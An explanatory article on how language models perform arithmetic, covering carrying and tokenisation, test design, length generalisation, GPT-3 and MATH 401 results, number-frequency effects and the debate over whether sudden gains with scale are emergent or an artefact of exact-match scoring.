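# Arithmetic in language models: gains with scale and failures on longer numbers

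## What an arithmetic test of a language model measures

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Its developers train it on large amounts of writing and do not program in rules of arithmetic. Large models still answer many sums correctly, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020 with additions and subtractions of a few digits, and researchers have been studying the limits of this ability since 2019. They have repeatedly found that accuracy on short sums rose, sometimes very suddenly, as models grew, and that accuracy falls, often to zero, as the operands (the numbers in a sum or product) get longer. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) class this loss of accuracy as a fundamental failure, meaning one that usually comes from the design of the models and appears across many tasks.

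Arithmetic became a standard test of language models because problems are easy to generate and check. A short script can produce as many new problems as needed, and since there are about $8 \times 10^{39}$ ordered pairs of twenty-digit numbers, a random pair has almost certainly never appeared in any training text. Each problem has one right answer, which can be checked without a human judge. Experimenters can also control the difficulty exactly, by adding a digit or a carry while keeping everything else the same. As Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, longer numbers enlarge the input without changing the rule of addition. Skill at harder mathematics does not reliably predict skill at arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from 2025, a year in which such systems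 won medals at mathematics competitions. Every model that worked without running code lost accuracy as the numbers grew.

### How a transformer answers a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes step by step. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model takes in and produces. In prose a token is roughly a word or part of one, while in a number it may be one digit or a group of two, three or more. Each token is converted into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the embeddings pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. In every layer, self-attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

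The program then picks a token, usually the most likely one in arithmetic tests, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The model therefore writes its answer from left to right and cannot change a digit it has already written. The tokeniser determines how many digits the model can write in one step. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write 402 as three tokens, with Llama-3-8B, which writes it as one.

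Self-attention has no built-in record of a token's position. This matters for numbers because 4,768 and 8,674 differ only in the order of their digits. Designers therefore add a position encoding, the part of the transformer that supplies each token's absolute position or its distance from other tokens.

### Adding from the wrong end

Schoolchildren learn to add in columns, starting from the right. When a column's total is 10 or more, they write its last digit and pass the rest, the carry, to the next column on the left. For 4,768 + 3,257 the work goes like this:

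| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 + 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 8,025. In the notation of Baeumel and colleagues, $t_i$ is the sum of the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the carry into that column. The digit to write is $s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10$ and the carry out is $c_{i+1} = \lfloor (t_i + c_i)/10 \rfloor$, with $c_0 = 0$. Each step needs two digits and one carry, which is already known when the step begins.

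A model that writes its answer in the usual order has to produce the 8 first. The thousands digits add up to 7, so the first digit is 8 only if there is a carry from the hundreds. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if there is one from the tens. There is, because 6 + 5 = 11, and this brings the hundreds to 10 and the thousands to 8. The model therefore has to take account of three columns before it writes anything.

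Changing one digit of an operand can change every digit of the sum. In 44,444 + 55,555 = 99,999, every column totals 9 and nothing carries. Raising the first number's units digit by one gives 44,445 + 55,555 = 100,000, which changes every digit of the answer and adds another. Raising the second number's units digit, the last digit the model reads, has the same effect. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) show in two lemmas in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that a procedure that writes the highest digit first needs all the digits of both operands from the start, whereas one that writes the lowest digit first can work with one column and a carry at a time.

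The first lemma describes what can happen, but random sums seldom come near that case. Two random digits total 9 one time in ten, so the column to the right of the first digit usually decides whether a carry reaches it. A model has to look beyond the next two columns only about once in a hundred sums. A model that ignored distant carries would therefore still get most first digits right, and a test on random short sums would rarely reveal the flaw. Random sampling skews the training data in a similar way. Lee and colleagues found that it yields almost no one-digit sums and too few three-digit sums with no carries or with three. They built training sets with equal shares of each number of carries, and accuracy improved. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that as a model learned five-digit addition, its error shrank more slowly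 on the higher digits than on the lower ones.

### Prompts, training and marking

The score also depends on how the experimenter asks the question. Few-shot prompting means including several solved examples in a model's input, without training it further. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave the open model GPT-J-6B additions in which one number was below 100 and the other at most 50. It got 1.6% right with no examples and 88.2% with two. The two examples probably showed the model what sort of answer to write rather than teaching it to add, so the 1.6% is probably not a measure of its ability to add.

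Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a model pretrained on general text by training it further on sums. Training from scratch starts from random parameters, so the model learns only from the data the experimenter supplies. Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters, from scratch. It is tiny compared with a commercial model, which makes it practical to train repeatedly under different conditions.

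A test must also specify whether the model may write out steps or run code before answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave the open model Olmo-3 addition problems in two forms, one asking for only the answer and one asking for a step-by-step solution. These are different tasks, because written steps let a model work out the carries before it writes the first digit of the answer. Running code changes the task even more. In tests by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs did best, mostly by adding the numbers in a few lines of Python. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

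The most common way to mark an answer is exact match, which gives 1 if every digit is right and 0 otherwise. An answer of 8,015 to the sum above therefore scores 0, the same as nonsense. Barman and colleagues still use exact match because scores for single digits can hide errors that occur together, and because they give easy marks for zeros that pad an answer to a fixed length.

Exact-match scoring still requires a rule for which part of the output counts as the answer. Bie and colleagues remove commas, pick the run of digits closest to the true sum and require it to match exactly, so an output that gives the correct sum and then a different number still passes. Barman and colleagues take the text before the first space and mark the answer wrong if that text is not a whole number. If the correct sum is 8025, the reply "The answer is 8025" would pass the first test and fail the second. The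 choice of rule matters little for a model trained on bare sums but more for a chat model.

### Four ways to make a problem new

A fair test uses problems that were not in the model's training data. But a problem can be new in several ways, and success with one kind of new problem is weak evidence of success with the others.

The mildest change from the training data is a new pair of numbers of a familiar length. Lee and colleagues kept 500 of the numbers below 1,000 out of the training data entirely, and a NanoGPT model that wrote its answers lowest digit first still scored 100% on sums that contained them, which recall of stored sums cannot explain. But accuracy can still fall on numbers of a familiar length. When the training data never had a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports a starker failure, in which models with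 the GPT-2 design trained on positive single-digit arithmetic could not extend it to zero.

Longer operands have caused most of the failures. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM-135M, a pretrained model with 135 million parameters, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. It scored 94.67% on new sums within that range, 15.85% when the operands had one or two digits more, and zero when they had three or four more. Barman and colleagues borrow an example from Saul Kripke called "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only seen sums of numbers below 57 has no evidence that the operation is addition rather than quus. Similarly, sums of up to six digits do not by themselves determine what the model should do with seven, so its failure is not absurd. Something else about the model or its training has to favour ordinary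 addition.

A test can instead keep the numbers short and use more of them. Baeumel and colleagues tested three models on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count, and the accuracy of all three fell steeply as the count rose. Adding more numbers also allows larger carries, from at most 1 with two operands to as much as 3 with four. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) treats length and count as separate things to extend.

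Depth is how many levels of brackets an expression has, one inside another. The expressions 900 − 418 − 273 − 106 and 900 − (418 − (273 − 106)) contain the same numbers and the same minus signs, but the first equals 103 and the second 649. To get the second right, a model has to evaluate the innermost bracket first and then work outwards. Song and colleagues describe a general weakness of this kind, in which models can solve each part of a problem but fail to combine the parts, and do worse as the number of combinations grows. Nested expressions also tend to be longer and contain more numbers, so a test of depth has to account for those differences.

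### Accuracy by length and length generalisation

Length generalisation usually means correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) applies the term to any length absent from training, and tests models trained on sequences of 40 symbols at lengths from 8 to 128. This distinction matters for arithmetic because Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on every length but one struggled with the missing length, even though its training data included longer sums.

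Under either definition, the experimenter has to know what the training data contained. This is easy for a model trained from scratch on generated sums, but usually impossible for a commercial model. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation and used the category "assumed shift" for experiments that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it, sometimes because the data are secret. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and obtained a useful curve of accuracy against length, but it does not show the length of the longest sums in the training data.

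Long numbers are also mostly rare, so when a pretrained model's accuracy declines with number length, the decline could reflect either length or rarity in the training text. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often each number occurred in GPT-J's training text, which is public. In multiplication with two solved examples, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of first operands than on the least frequent tenth, although all of these operands were below 100. Part of this gap may be due to common numbers such as 10 and 50 being easy to multiply by, so it may not measure the effect of frequency alone.

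A failure on an arithmetic test is easier to interpret than a success. If a pretrained model cannot add sixty-digit numbers, it lacks a reliable method for them, whatever it trained on. If it can, it may have extended what it learned from shorter sums, or it may have trained on sixty-digit ones. The same is true of fine-tuned models like SmolLM-135M, whose earlier training text may well have contained long sums. That exposure could inflate a model's score beyond six digits, but it would not explain a score of zero.

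An arithmetic test can be ambiguous even when researchers control all the sums in the training data. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) describes small models trained on ordinary text mixed with additions of numbers up to 999, where each problem came after about 500 tokens of text. Even models that solved nearly all such problems in the usual position were erratic when a problem came at the very start of a sequence, though the sums were no harder. A longer sum also puts digits in new positions, which may partly explain a collapse in accuracy beyond the trained length. Barman and colleagues add that a test on longer operands checks two abilities at once, representing a longer numeral and carrying out the addition, and that their own measurements inside the models do not fully separate the two.

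## What GPT-3 and later general models could calculate

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, to predict ordinary text and did not fine-tune it on arithmetic. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested its arithmetic on ten tasks in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Eight tasks covered addition and subtraction, each with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. Another was multiplication of numbers below 100, and the last combined three single digits with brackets, as in 6 + (4 × 8). Each task had 2,000 random problems in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and only exact answers counted as correct. The prompt included zero, one or 50 solved examples.

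The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column is for the next largest model in the series, which had 13 billion parameters.

| Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 50 examples | 13B model, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
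| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
| Three digits with brackets | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 10.0 |

Accuracy fell steeply between three and four digits, but length was not the only difficulty. The bracket problems used the smallest numbers, and GPT-3 got only about a fifth of them right. It was also better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, possibly because about half of random three-digit addition problems have four-digit answers, while a difference never has more digits than the larger number.

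Solved examples helped on every task. On two-digit addition, one example produced nearly all the gain, which fits the idea that examples mainly show a model what sort of answer to write. That idea fits the longer sums less well, because one example already shows the format, yet going from one to 50 raised accuracy on four-digit addition from 14.0% to 25.5%.

The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit problems right, but only one in 2,000 five-digit additions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists scores for eight sizes of model, and those below 13 billion parameters did worse still. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 11.9% on two-digit addition. With no examples, GPT-3 beat the 13-billion-parameter model with 50 examples on nine of the ten tasks. The gap between them depends somewhat on the prompt, since the smaller model scored 73.0% on two-digit addition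 with one example and only 55.5% with 50. Researchers later cited jumps like the one from the 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 as evidence that abilities emerge suddenly with size.

### The search for memorised sums

The training data of a model trained on a large part of the web may contain some of the sums in a test and their answers. Brown and colleagues therefore searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit test problems, looking for each addition in two forms, such as "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and, in a similar search, 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly when given 50 examples, so recall of those 17 would account for about 1% of its correct answers.

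The search could have missed many matches. For 556 plus 497, one of the test problems, a literal search for the two patterns would miss "556+497" without spaces, the same numbers in the opposite order, a sum set out in columns, "the sum of 556 and 497", and an invoice that lists both amounts above their total. But even if the search missed nine matches in ten, the training data would have contained only about 170 of the 2,000 additions, far too few to explain a score of 80%.

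The evidence against memorization is weaker for two-digit sums, which the search did not cover. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, and a large collection of web text could contain most of their sums in some form. GPT-3 may therefore have relied much more on recall for its perfect score on two-digit addition than for its 80% on three-digit addition.

Brown and colleagues also examined GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than looking up the answer in a stored table. But a model that had memorised only the 100 sums of two single digits, and applied them column by column, would also fail to carry.

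A model that added each column separately and never carried would do much worse than GPT-3 on three-digit sums. It would get a sum right only if the units and the tens each totaled 9 or less, assuming it wrote out the total of the leftmost column in full. Two random digits total 9 or less 55% of the time, so this happens in $0.55^2$, or about 30%, of cases. GPT-3 scored 80.4%, so it must have got right at least seven in ten of the sums that needed a carry from one column to the next. Neither stored answers nor stored single-digit sums are therefore enough to explain its three-digit result.

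### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi and colleagues argued that the search for exact phrases was too narrow a check, because a model may never have read a particular sum but still have read the numbers in it millions of times. They could not repeat the search for GPT-3, because OpenAI had not released its training data, so they used GPT-J-6B and two smaller models from the research group EleutherAI. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text.

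They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile. They also counted how often two numbers from a problem appeared within five words of each other, and how often one of the operands appeared that close to the correct answer. For 24 × 18 = 432, this gives a count for 24, a count for 24 near 18 and a count for 24 near 432. They then ranked the numbers or pairs by frequency and measured the gap in accuracy between the most frequent tenth and the least frequent tenth.

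The 77.6-point gap in multiplication comes from the first version of this work, which used second operands no higher than 50. A revised version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), used all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 and a better method of extracting numbers from the text. With two solved examples, GPT-J-6B got 25.5% of the multiplications right, and the gap between frequent and rare operands was 69.2 points. For addition, accuracy was 80.6% and the gap was 29.2 points.

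The accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths was widest, at 87.0 points, when Razeghi and colleagues ranked multiplications by how often an operand occurred near the answer. The model therefore got at least 87% right in the most frequent tenth and at most 13% right in the least frequent. Accuracy was also more than 20 points higher for multiplications with 24 than for those with 23, which is rarer in the Pile. Asked for 23 × 18, the model answered 462 instead of 414. Even the "rare" numbers in this experiment occur millions of times, so they were not simply missing from the training data.

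GPT-J-6B's accuracy on multiplication cannot be fully explained by direct recall of products it had read. When Razeghi and colleagues removed the problems whose numbers often occurred together, accuracy on the rest still rose with the frequency of the individual numbers.

The correlation also does not show that frequency caused the difference, and Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that it does. Common numbers may also be easier to multiply. When the second operand could go up to 99 instead of 50, accuracy in multiplication with two examples fell from 35.9% to 25.5%, probably because the problems were harder. To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often certain numbers occur. Razeghi and colleagues recommended such experiments.

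The size of the gap also depends on a model's overall accuracy, since a model that gets everything right has no gap. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J-6B, given 16 examples, made no mistakes converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. When it converted years into months, which requires multiplying by 12, its accuracy with the same number of examples was 56.7% and the gap was 58.7 points. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, so it could not show a frequency effect there either. Its scores on four and five digits were low enough for an effect to appear, but nobody outside OpenAI could measure one without the training data.

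The correlation shows that GPT-J-6B did not apply a reliable rule for multiplication. A model that did would do as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J-6B did worse with 23.

### What 9% at five digits can mean

GPT-3 got about a quarter of the four-digit problems right and 9–10% of the five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues thought these scores suggested "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits". In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*, Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2022) instead took the weak five-digit results to suggest that GPT-3 had not really learned to add and could not extend its ability to numbers of arbitrary length.

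The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because nobody knows which problem lengths were in GPT-3's training data. Web text contains plenty of five-digit numbers, such as those in accounts and statistics, and surely some sums of them, but Brown and colleagues searched the training data only for three-digit problems. The 9.3% score also comes from the test with 50 solved examples in the prompt, which would have been five-digit additions; with no examples, the score was 0.7%. Five digits were therefore not a new length in the sense that matters for length generalisation.

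Brown and colleagues drew each number in the "five-digit" problems at random from 0 to 99,999, so about 19% of the problems contain at least one number with fewer than five digits. (Similarly, one of their "four-digit" additions is 9,923 + 617.) That 19% is about twice the share of five-digit problems that GPT-3 got right. In principle, all of its correct answers could have come from the problems with shorter numbers, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

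A model can score 9% without carrying. The method described above, which adds each column and never carries, gets $0.55^{n-1}$ of random $n$-digit sums right. A similar method for subtraction works column by column, subtracting the smaller number from the larger without borrowing. It is right whenever no digit of the larger number is smaller than the digit below it, which has probability $2 \times 0.55^n - 0.1^n$. The table compares these figures with GPT-3's scores when given 50 examples, all in per cent.

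| Digits | GPT-3, addition | Adding without carrying | GPT-3, subtraction | Subtracting without borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 98.9 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 30.3 | 94.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 25.5 | 16.6 | 26.8 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

GPT-3 scored far higher on two- and three-digit addition than a method that ignores carries would, but about the same on five-digit addition. The match may well be a coincidence, since GPT-3 could have solved some sums with carries and failed on some without them. Separate scores for problems with and without carries would show whether it is. But the overall score is no evidence that GPT-3 could carry reliably across five columns.

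The fall in accuracy doesn't prove the opposite view either. Muffo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a model with about 117 million parameters, on 12,000 additions, split equally among two-, three-, four- and five-digit problems. They tested it on the problems OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It scored 53.35% at two digits, 5.6% at three, 0.05% at four and zero at five. Its training data included all four lengths, so it didn't fail at five digits because that length was new to it. Longer sums are harder to learn, at least for a small model with this much training, and GPT-3's accuracy could have fallen for the same reason.

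GPT-3's five-digit score shows that it could calculate in some fashion on pairs of numbers it had never seen, which is the mildest kind of generalisation. There are 10 billion ordered pairs of numbers below 100,000, and the model cannot have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. It also could not have got 186 of 2,000 answers exactly right by guessing.

### MATH 401 and the models of 2023

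Three years later the best general models did much better. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called MATH 401, which consists of Euler's equation, $e^{i\pi} + 1 = 0$, and 16 groups of 25 problems. The groups range from sums of numbers no larger than 10 to logarithms, and include addition and subtraction of numbers with up to twelve digits and multiplication of five-digit numbers. The scoring program took the last number in a model's reply, ignoring anything in brackets, and accepted it if it was within 0.001 of the correct value.

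Yuan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT with open models such as Meta's LLaMA and Galactica, a model trained on scientific text. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Problems | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | InstructGPT | Galactica 120B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 99 | 97 | 83 | 69 | 44 |
| Multiplication | 67 | 65 | 59 | 43 | 35 |
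| Division | 100 | 80 | 80 | 24 | 8 |
| Powers | 50 | 50 | 36 | 44 | 22 |
| Trigonometry | 68 | 44 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Logarithms | 76 | 56 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Long expressions with brackets | 96 | 68 | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Big numbers | 48 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 401 problems | 84 | 74 | 57 | 45 | 28 |

Some of these averages combine very different results. GPT-4, which averaged 67% in multiplication, solved all the products of whole numbers below 100 and of decimals below 10, but none of the 25 products of numbers up to 100,000. ChatGPT also failed on all 25. It gave 1,551,402,068 for 71,786 × 21,638, when the correct product is 1,553,305,468. The first three digits and the last two are right, and the error is about 0.1%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was not using a calculator.

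Both models did much better on long additions. The big-number category appears to combine the twelve-digit additions and subtractions with the five-digit products. Since both models got every product wrong, their scores imply that GPT-4 solved about 24 of the 25 long additions and subtractions and ChatGPT about 20. GPT-3 had solved fewer than one in ten five-digit additions and subtractions. These figures are rough because each of the 25 problems is worth four percentage points.

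Parameter count explains little of the variation in scores on this test. Galactica scored 45.14% with both 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, and LLaMA did slightly worse with 65 billion than with 30 billion. Later training seems to have mattered more. Yuan and colleagues list three OpenAI models as having 175 billion parameters or as variants of the same series. Codex, trained on program code, scored 21.7%. A version trained to follow instructions scored 42.9%, and one with further training on human feedback scored 56.6%. OpenAI did not disclose the training data for these models, so the improvement could have come from the training method or from more arithmetic in the data.

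The conditions also differed between models. Yuan and colleagues tried several prompts on most models and reported the best result for each. LLaMA 65B scored 28.4% with a prompt that opens an equation in the typesetting language LaTeX, but 4.7% with the prompt "Calculate:". GPT-4 wrote out its working on every long expression, while ChatGPT sometimes answered straight away and was then usually wrong. Part of GPT-4's lead on those problems therefore came from writing out its working, and not only from calculating better.

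MATH 401 has the same weakness as the GPT-3 experiment for longer numbers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what the models had trained on. They instead divided the problems into easy ones, which might have been in the training data, and hard ones, which they considered very unlikely to have been. They treated success on the hard problems as extrapolation. GPT-4 scored 67% on these, ChatGPT 49% and InstructGPT 22%, while no other model scored above 12%.

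That guess is reasonable for individual problems but much weaker for number lengths, because a developer can easily generate millions of twelve-digit sums for training. OpenAI had also announced an improvement in ChatGPT's mathematics in January 2023, two months before the test, and Yuan and colleagues had no access to an earlier version for comparison.

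## Sudden gains with model size and the effect of the scoring rule

As language models grow, their arithmetic can improve much more abruptly than their general ability to predict text. Researchers measure that ability by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power.

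A single skill can improve abruptly even while a model's loss falls smoothly with scale, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Their first example was three-digit addition by the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. In their view, any one task is such a small part of what a model can write that performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves. They compared this to weather, which is harder to forecast for a day than for a season. They also worried that if developers cannot foresee when a model will learn to add, they may not foresee when it will acquire a harmful ability.

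### What counts as emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it, so extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb. They measured size mainly in training operations, the elementary calculations that a computer carries out to train a model. They placed the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model, and the threshold for four and five digits at about $3 \times 10^{23}$, which corresponds to GPT-3 itself. (Scratchpads, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, had a threshold of their own: they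 helped with eight-digit addition only from about 40 million parameters.)

"Having" an ability here only means doing clearly better than chance. A model that guesses gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options but almost nothing on five-digit sums, so even a score of a few per cent on those sums counts as emergence. GPT-3 still failed most of the four- and five-digit problems, and the 13-billion-parameter model did much worse on three-digit addition than a method that never carries. Neither model had learned, in the everyday sense, to add numbers of those lengths.

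The thresholds are also imprecise, because the GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Training the larger model took nearly 14 times as many operations as training the smaller one. Accuracy on four-digit sums could have started rising anywhere in that gap, and it could have risen gradually.

Google's LaMDA models showed a similar pattern on an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many research groups. The test covers three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With two solved examples in the prompt, the GPT-3 models scored near zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, and the LaMDA models until the 68-billion-parameter version, which took about five times as much computation to train. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat a threshold as a fixed property of a task, and expected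 that better data or training methods could lower it.

Arithmetic seems to be a less typical case of emergence than its fame suggests. Wei and colleagues classified 210 BIG-Bench tasks, with two of them sorting the tasks by hand. They listed the test just described, which BIG-Bench calls "modified arithmetic", as emergent, but listed "simple arithmetic" and four variants of it among the tasks on which performance rose smoothly. Overall, a relatively low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent, which Wei and colleagues found unexpected because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples.

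### How exact match can make a steady gain look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, regardless of the other tokens. It then gets an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right with probability $p^L$, and this is its expected score under exact match. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores compare as follows:

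| Probability that a token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

As $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.80, each percentage point of improvement adds about one point to the exact-match score. Between 0.80 and 0.95, each point adds about three. The number of wrong tokens falls at the same rate throughout. A researcher who looks only at exact match will therefore see little progress at first and then a great deal, even if $p$ improves steadily.

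To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token follows a power law, $(N/c)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token,

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L(N/c)^{\alpha}}.$$

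They offered this form only as an illustration. In it, the length of the answer multiplies the loss, so a model needs one-fifth of the loss to reach the same accuracy on five-token answers as on one-token answers. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, the model must be about 210 times larger.

Graphs of emergence usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the formula produces curves of the same shape for short and long answers, with the curve for long answers further to the right. Within the range of sizes a developer has trained, accuracy may already be rising on short answers while it is still close to zero on long ones. This fits the order of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported, with three-digit sums first and longer ones later.

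The derivation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Arithmetic errors have specific causes, and Bie and colleagues attributed more than half of every tested model's mistakes to carries and misaligned digits. The distortion from exact match depends on how errors cluster. If a model gets 80% of tokens right in five-token answers, independent errors would give an exact match of 33%. But exact match could be as low as 0%, if every answer has one wrong token, or as high as 80%, if all the errors fall in a fifth of the answers. In the latter case, exact match equals the per-token accuracy $p$, so there is no distortion.

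$L$ counts tokens, not digits. Schaeffer and colleagues used the example of an $L$-digit sum with $L$ tokens, but a model that writes three digits in one token has fewer chances to make an error on the same number. The effect of exact match should be weaker for such a model.

### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the answers by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size under exact match, but the same answers improved more evenly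 from each size to the next when scored by edit distance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then checked whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. On a test of 2,000 problems, like OpenAI's, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.05%. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.2, its expected exact-match score is 0.03%, and it has a better than even chance of getting all 2,000 problems wrong. They generated additional problems and found that all four models did better than chance on both tasks. The smaller models also differed in accuracy, which could not be seen in the flat part of the original curve. Accuracy fell by roughly the same factor for each token added to the answer, as $p^L$ predicts.

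This experiment shows that partial credit reveals progress that exact match misses, but it is weaker evidence that the progress is smooth. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, and the dispute is about what happens between them. With four points on the graph, a steady rise and a jump between those two sizes would look alike.

Most of the paper's other evidence comes from outside arithmetic. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives full marks when the model rates the right option highest. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an artificial case of emergence in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size, but performance seemed to jump when they gave credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

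Schaeffer and colleagues made their conclusion more cautious after the preprint. There, they wrote that the researcher's choice of score creates emergent abilities. In the NeurIPS version, they wrote that the choice of score can explain these abilities without any fundamental change in the models. They also wrote in the preprint that large language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their argument concerns only the ones claimed so far.

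### Is a nearly right sum worth anything?

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They warned that exact match could make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They also measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks, including modified arithmetic. The loss improved with size even among small models that got almost no answers exactly right. On this point, their findings agree with those of Schaeffer and colleagues.

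They still thought the scoring rule did not fully explain the sudden gains. Emergence also appeared in classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and cannot be marked wrong for one bad digit in a long answer. For modified arithmetic and two other tasks, the loss also had an "elbow" at the model size where exact match began to rise sharply. This fits poorly with the power-law account, because a power law flattens out as models grow and has no bend at a particular size.

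But in the case of arithmetic, the elbow is not strong evidence. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's later reply to the critics, describes the loss for modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the error rate. Its clearer example of an elbow is the task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet.

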